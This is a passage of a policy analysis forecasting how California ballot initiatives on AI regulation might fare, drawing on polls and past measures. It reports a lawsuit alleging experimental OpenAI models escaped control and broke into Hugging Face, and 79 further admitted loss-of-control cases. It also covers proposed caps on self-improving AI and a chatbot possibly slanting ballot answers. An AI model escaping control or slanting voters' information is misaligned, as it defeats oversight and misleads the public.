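From October 19 to 22, 2026, the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt's firm, Inquire, surveyed 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio. The margin of error was 4.4 points in each state, according to Stanciuc. In both states, 67 percent wanted "reasonable AI safety measures" even if other countries sometimes took the lead in AI, while about a quarter preferred to put innovation first, with fewer rules. Republicans favored safety measures by 50 percent to 39 in Iowa and 56 to 38 in Ohio.

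Inquire also tested ten proposals, and each had at least 73 percent support in both states. Government safety testing before a model's release got 85 percent in Iowa and 87 in Ohio. Bans on chatbot relationships with minors and on instructions for self-harm had the lowest support, at 73 to 77 percent.

These numbers are very high, but the questions were easy to agree with. Few people will tell a pollster that they oppose "reasonable" safety measures, and the poll presented the proposals without costs or counterarguments. Stanciuc notes that the polling memo doesn't identify who paid for the poll. Iowa also has no initiative process.

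The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a less leading question in February and March 2026. Gioino reports that 65 percent of Americans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including 53 percent of Republicans. In the summer of 2025, Klaus and colleagues asked Californians how concerned they were about family members using AI for companionship, and 46 percent were concerned while 43 percent were not.

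Two 2024 polls on California's SB 1047 show how much wording can matter. The bill, which legislators had passed, would have made companies test their largest AI models for the risk of catastrophes, according to *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* (Myrow, 2026), an NPR story that first ran in August 2024. Seventy percent of respondents supported the bill when the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, told them that it required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Support was 28 percent when the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents about a new state agency, huge fines on small startups and companies leaving the state.

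Support changed by 42 points depending on how the question described the bill. The institute's question left out the costs, while the chamber's left out the danger and mentioned startups, most of which the bill didn't cover because it applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Voters hear both descriptions during a ballot campaign. Gioino compares AI regulation with background checks for gun buyers, which nearly 90 percent of Americans support in polls. Ballot measures to expand those checks got 59 percent of the vote in Washington in 2014, and just over 50 percent in Nevada and 48 percent in Maine in 2016. If support for AI testing fell as much between poll and vote, Ohio's 87 percent would drop to between 45 and 56 percent. Three votes on guns are a crude guide to a vote on AI, but a better one than the raw poll.

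### How AI differs from ride-hailing

Proposition 22, the measure that kept drivers as contractors, is the obvious model for a company that wants to write its own law, but an AI company would lack some of Uber's advantages. The Proposition 22 campaign could present itself as a defense of hundreds of thousands of drivers whose income was at stake. AI companies employ relatively few people, most of them well paid, and the workers with the strongest feelings about AI may be those who fear losing their jobs to it. An AI campaign could still feature small businesses, or disabled people who rely on a chatbot every day.

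Like Uber with its app, an AI company could show a message to every Californian who opens its chatbot, at almost no cost. Voters will also ask chatbots to explain the ballot, so the company will have to decide how its chatbot answers questions about a measure that would regulate it. If the company were caught slanting those answers, the other side would have its best material for ads.

AI companies also disagree with one another, whereas Uber, Lyft and DoorDash backed the same measure in 2020. Altman asked the Senate for regulation in 2023 but said in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei has consistently supported regulation. A safety measure might therefore have corporate money behind it, as right to repair did in Massachusetts, where parts retailers matched the carmakers' spending. But Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions to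 a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it paid for election work, and a company that favors safety tests may still oppose lawsuits or a ban.

Finally, legislators are already regulating AI. California has laws on safety disclosure by frontier developers (SB 53), independent verification (SB 813) and the registration of AI auditors (AB 1405). On November 18, 2026, a state agency published recommendations that Newsom had ordered. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that they call for the state to set baseline standards, require independent testing from training to deployment, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown or cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*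 (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly when he takes office in January.

On December 7, the first day of the new session, Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers can use for self-improvement and make them wait before using new models to train others. The state's emergency services office would adjust both limits every quarter. Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the wider package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

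This activity makes an initiative by safety groups less necessary, but it might lead the companies to propose one. The ride-hailing companies turned to a ballot initiative only after the legislature passed AB 5. If Becker's bill becomes law in October 2027, developers could also use a veto referendum to suspend it until November 2028. Legislators could prevent that by passing the bill as an urgency statute, which takes a two-thirds vote.

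### Four measures and their likeliest endings

The percentages below are judgments based on a handful of precedents. They assume that someone has filed the measure.

| Measure | Closest precedent | Likeliest ending | Rough chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duties on frontier developers | 2018 privacy initiative | Sponsor drops or withdraws it for a bill | 65% |
| Right to sue for AI harms | Rival measures settled by SB 623 | Sponsor withdraws it for a narrower bill | 50% |
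| Mild duties with a liability shield | Proposition 22 | Company drops it before a vote | 60% |
| Ban or moratorium | Nuclear power initiatives of 1976 | Too few signatures | 85% |

### Safety duties on frontier developers

The November recommendations are nearly a complete outline of this measure. A safety group would file it in July 2027 in case Becerra vetoed Becker's bill or lobbyists got its main provisions removed. Encode and the Secure AI Project, the advocacy groups sponsoring the bill, would be natural proponents, though they would need a donor to fund the petition.

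Developers who wanted weaker rules could file a rival measure that made a published safety plan sufficient, with a clause overriding the stricter measure if the rival got more votes. They would probably wait to see whether the stricter measure was collecting signatures, because a rival would need its own petition and they might get the same result from a friendly amendment to the bill.

Bargaining would be easier than it was for the billionaire tax because the governor wants a law. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) also came from a popular subject, a credible petition and officials willing to pass something. SB 1119, the 2026 chatbot law, passed even though the petition behind it had stopped. Activists also seem to expect the legislature to act. *We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* (Ben AI Safety, 2026) proposes to get the recommendations enacted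 by May 2027 through phone calls to legislators. The figure of 23,552 comes from a model of messaging campaigns and deserves little trust, but calls cost much less than collecting 623,000 signatures.

If the measure did reach voters, its supporters would have a strong opening argument. Bonta's office sued OpenAI in November, alleging that experimental models had escaped the company's control and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and other systems. Focal News reports that OpenAI has since admitted to 79 more cases in which it lost control of a model or a model reached outside networks. Supporters would say that companies with that record shouldn't judge their own safety.

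Opponents would say that a state office can't write sensible rules for a technology that changes every few months, and that developers would take their jobs and taxes elsewhere. The tax argument has force in California, where the top 1 percent of earners pay nearly half of the personal income tax (Austin, 2026, *California billionaire tax proposal has enough support*). Walters (2026) argues in *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics* that the politicians who want tougher AI rules also depend on AI stock gains to support the state budget.

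The measure would probably start with a large lead and end in a close vote. Even if it passed, the win could be temporary, because a federal law preempting state rules on AI development would affect this kind of measure most. Some bill will probably replace the initiative, but its strength is much harder to predict and would depend most on whether the petition had already qualified.

### A right to sue for AI harms

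SB 1119 already lets families sue over some harms that chatbots cause children. A broader measure would cover adults, and perhaps people who never used the system, such as patients of a hospital that criminals attacked using an AI model. Under ordinary negligence law, those patients would have to prove that the developer was careless and that this led to the attack. A measure could instead require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care.

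Trial lawyers would be the most likely sponsors, perhaps with a campaign led publicly by parents whose children were harmed. The companies would probably respond with a measure to cap lawyers' fees, the tactic Uber used in 2025. Each side would then have a measure that could hurt the other, which is how SB 623 came about.

The chance of a deal depends heavily on how the measure calculates damages. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users in California, the company leaves out a required safeguard, and the law sets damages at $5,000 per violation. The company owes $50 billion if every user counts as a violation, but $5 million if only the 1,000 people with proven injuries count.

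Under the bargaining model from the privacy fight, with $50 billion at stake and $400 million in combined campaign costs, the two sides could settle only if their estimates of the measure's chance of passing were within 0.8 percentage points of each other. A sponsor who wants a bill should therefore limit the damages the measure allows. Sponsors will be tempted to seek large damages to frighten the companies into talks, but they may end up with a campaign instead.

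During the campaign, supporters could tell the story of one family and ask who should pay for what happened to them. The companies would answer that lawyers would collect most of the money and that free chatbots would disappear or refuse to discuss anything sensitive. Opponents of food labeling used the threat of lawsuits effectively in 2012, and this measure would do little besides allow lawsuits. Even if no judge struck down the whole law, companies would raise Section 230 and the First Amendment in many cases.

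The 50 percent estimate is close to a guess. SB 623 is the only precedent with the same kinds of opponents on both sides, and Uber, as a single company, could decide quickly. But the companies don't legally have to consent to a settlement. It requires only a proponent willing to withdraw the measure and a legislature willing to pass the bill. California's legislators showed some willingness in 2026 when they restored a provision letting families sue to the chatbot bill.

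### A company law with a liability shield

OpenAI's December 2025 filing repeated an existing law and made it harder to amend. A more ambitious version would add modest duties, such as yearly audits and parental controls, and exempt companies that complied from negligence liability. It would sound like regulation to the public while protecting those companies from juries.

The argument for giving compliant companies immunity is better than its critics would admit. A developer can follow the law if it knows exactly what the law requires, whereas a jury decides with hindsight what would have been reasonable. But anyone injured by a compliant company would get nothing, and the company would have written both the duties and the immunity.

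Sponsors could easily afford the petition stage. Trial lawyers and children's groups would almost certainly file a rival measure, and the attorney general's office, which is suing OpenAI, would write the title. Becerra, who was attorney general when the office wrote the title that Uber and its allies failed to overturn in 2020, would now negotiate over any bill as governor.

A company would have trouble getting the liability shield in a deal, since legislators have recently moved the other way. Its next best use of the initiative would be to threaten a costly campaign, win some concessions, and withdraw the measure. OpenAI merged its 2025 filing with its opponent's and then let it lapse. A federal law would also be cheaper to pursue and could block state AI rules everywhere at once. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes blocking those rules as a main aim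 of the industry's political spending.

If the companies did go to a vote, they would need to convince voters that rejecting the measure would take away something they use. That worked for Uber when a court order was about to take effect. A liability shield has no comparable deadline, and voters would not immediately lose their chatbots if it failed. The single-subject rule in Massachusetts would probably keep the measure off the ballot, as it did the ride-hailing companies' first proposals, but California's courts would probably allow it.

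This is the least certain of the four forecasts. One law that threatened the companies' business, as AB 5 did, could change their calculation. A well-funded measure might then go to a vote, and the Proposition 22 campaign shows that it could win.

### A ban or moratorium

Drafters could model a state measure on the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A state version would probably come from a grassroots group, and most such groups can't pay for a petition. Conserve Ohio had an easier subject, data centers, and still missed its 2026 deadline.

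Californians voted on nuclear power in June 1976, although Klaus and colleagues write that voters have rarely, if ever, decided on powerful technologies like nuclear energy. Proposition 15 would have restricted nuclear plants unless the legislature was satisfied about their safety and insurers accepted full liability. Shortly before the vote, legislators passed milder laws that blocked new plants until the federal government had a way to dispose of the waste. Voters then rejected the initiative by about two to one. Similar measures failed in six other states that November.

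In 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld the California legislature's moratorium against a preemption challenge, because the state had justified it on economic grounds and federal law reserved only radiation safety to the federal government. So the campaign got most of what it wanted in California despite losing at the polls. An AI ban would have its best chance of influencing policy in the same way, by making a temporary cap like Becker's look moderate.

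A wealthy donor could get a ban onto the ballot. The contest would then resemble Proposition 40, with an industry fighting for its existence in the state and a governor worried about revenue. Supporters would argue that nobody should build a system that designs its own successors until someone can show how to control it, because a loss of control, unlike a delay, may be irreversible. Opponents would reply that California can stop the work only within its borders, and that developers would move it to Texas. That is a serious objection to a state ban, even for people who would welcome a national one. A measure that tried to regulate training in Texas would run into the constitutional limits on regulating other states' business.

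The forecast that the petition would fail is the most likely of the four to be right, provided no rich sponsor appears. No reliable poll measures how much support a ban would have after a campaign, and the local votes on data centers are a poor substitute.

### Whether voters should decide technical rules

An AI rule can stop working even if its wording stays the same. Suppose a measure included a cap like the one in Becker's bill and fixed it at 10 percent of a developer's computing power. A company with a million chips could use 100,000 of them for self-improvement. If it had three million chips a year later, it could use 300,000 and still comply. Under the bill, officials could tighten the cap within three months, but a cap set by an initiative without an amendment clause would stay in place until another election.

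Klaus and colleagues report that Californians consistently say it is good that a majority of voters can make laws, but complain that measures are too complicated and too numerous and that special interests have too much influence. Wagner (2026), in *Feeling overwhelmed by your ballot?*, says that Californians have voted on more initiatives than voters in any other state. A voter with 14 propositions to decide is unlikely to study how an AI measure defines a frontier model.

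Experts and legislators can also act faster than a ballot initiative allows. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Newsom turned to a group of scholars for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they produced, drew on research, historical cases and simulations. It became the basis of SB 53, which he signed a year after the veto. An initiative filed on the day of the veto could not have gone to voters until November 2026.

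But the expert route produced a weaker law. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, and by November 2026 another group of advisers was telling the state that disclosure was not enough. A popular rule can take a long time to pass when its benefits are spread thinly and its costs fall on a few companies. The initiative exists for cases in which legislators listen to donors more than to voters. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of the contributions to outside groups in California's 2026 legislative races.

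A ballot measure attracts more money than a bill does, but a committee chair or governor can't quietly stop it. That is an advantage when the companies affected donate to the legislators.

Much of the dispute over AI is about how much risk the public should accept, who should pay when something goes wrong, and whether a company may inspect itself. Engineers can estimate how often a safeguard fails, but they have no special authority on these questions. Voters can answer them as well as legislators can, and the answers don't go out of date when developers find a cheaper way to train a model.

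That suggests a measure that sets the duty, names who checks compliance and who may sue, and leaves the specific numbers to an agency with the funding and independence to revise them. Proposition 24 did something like this for privacy, but the agency it created later narrowed its own rules under pressure, so a sponsor who delegates the details also has to consider who appoints the agency's board.
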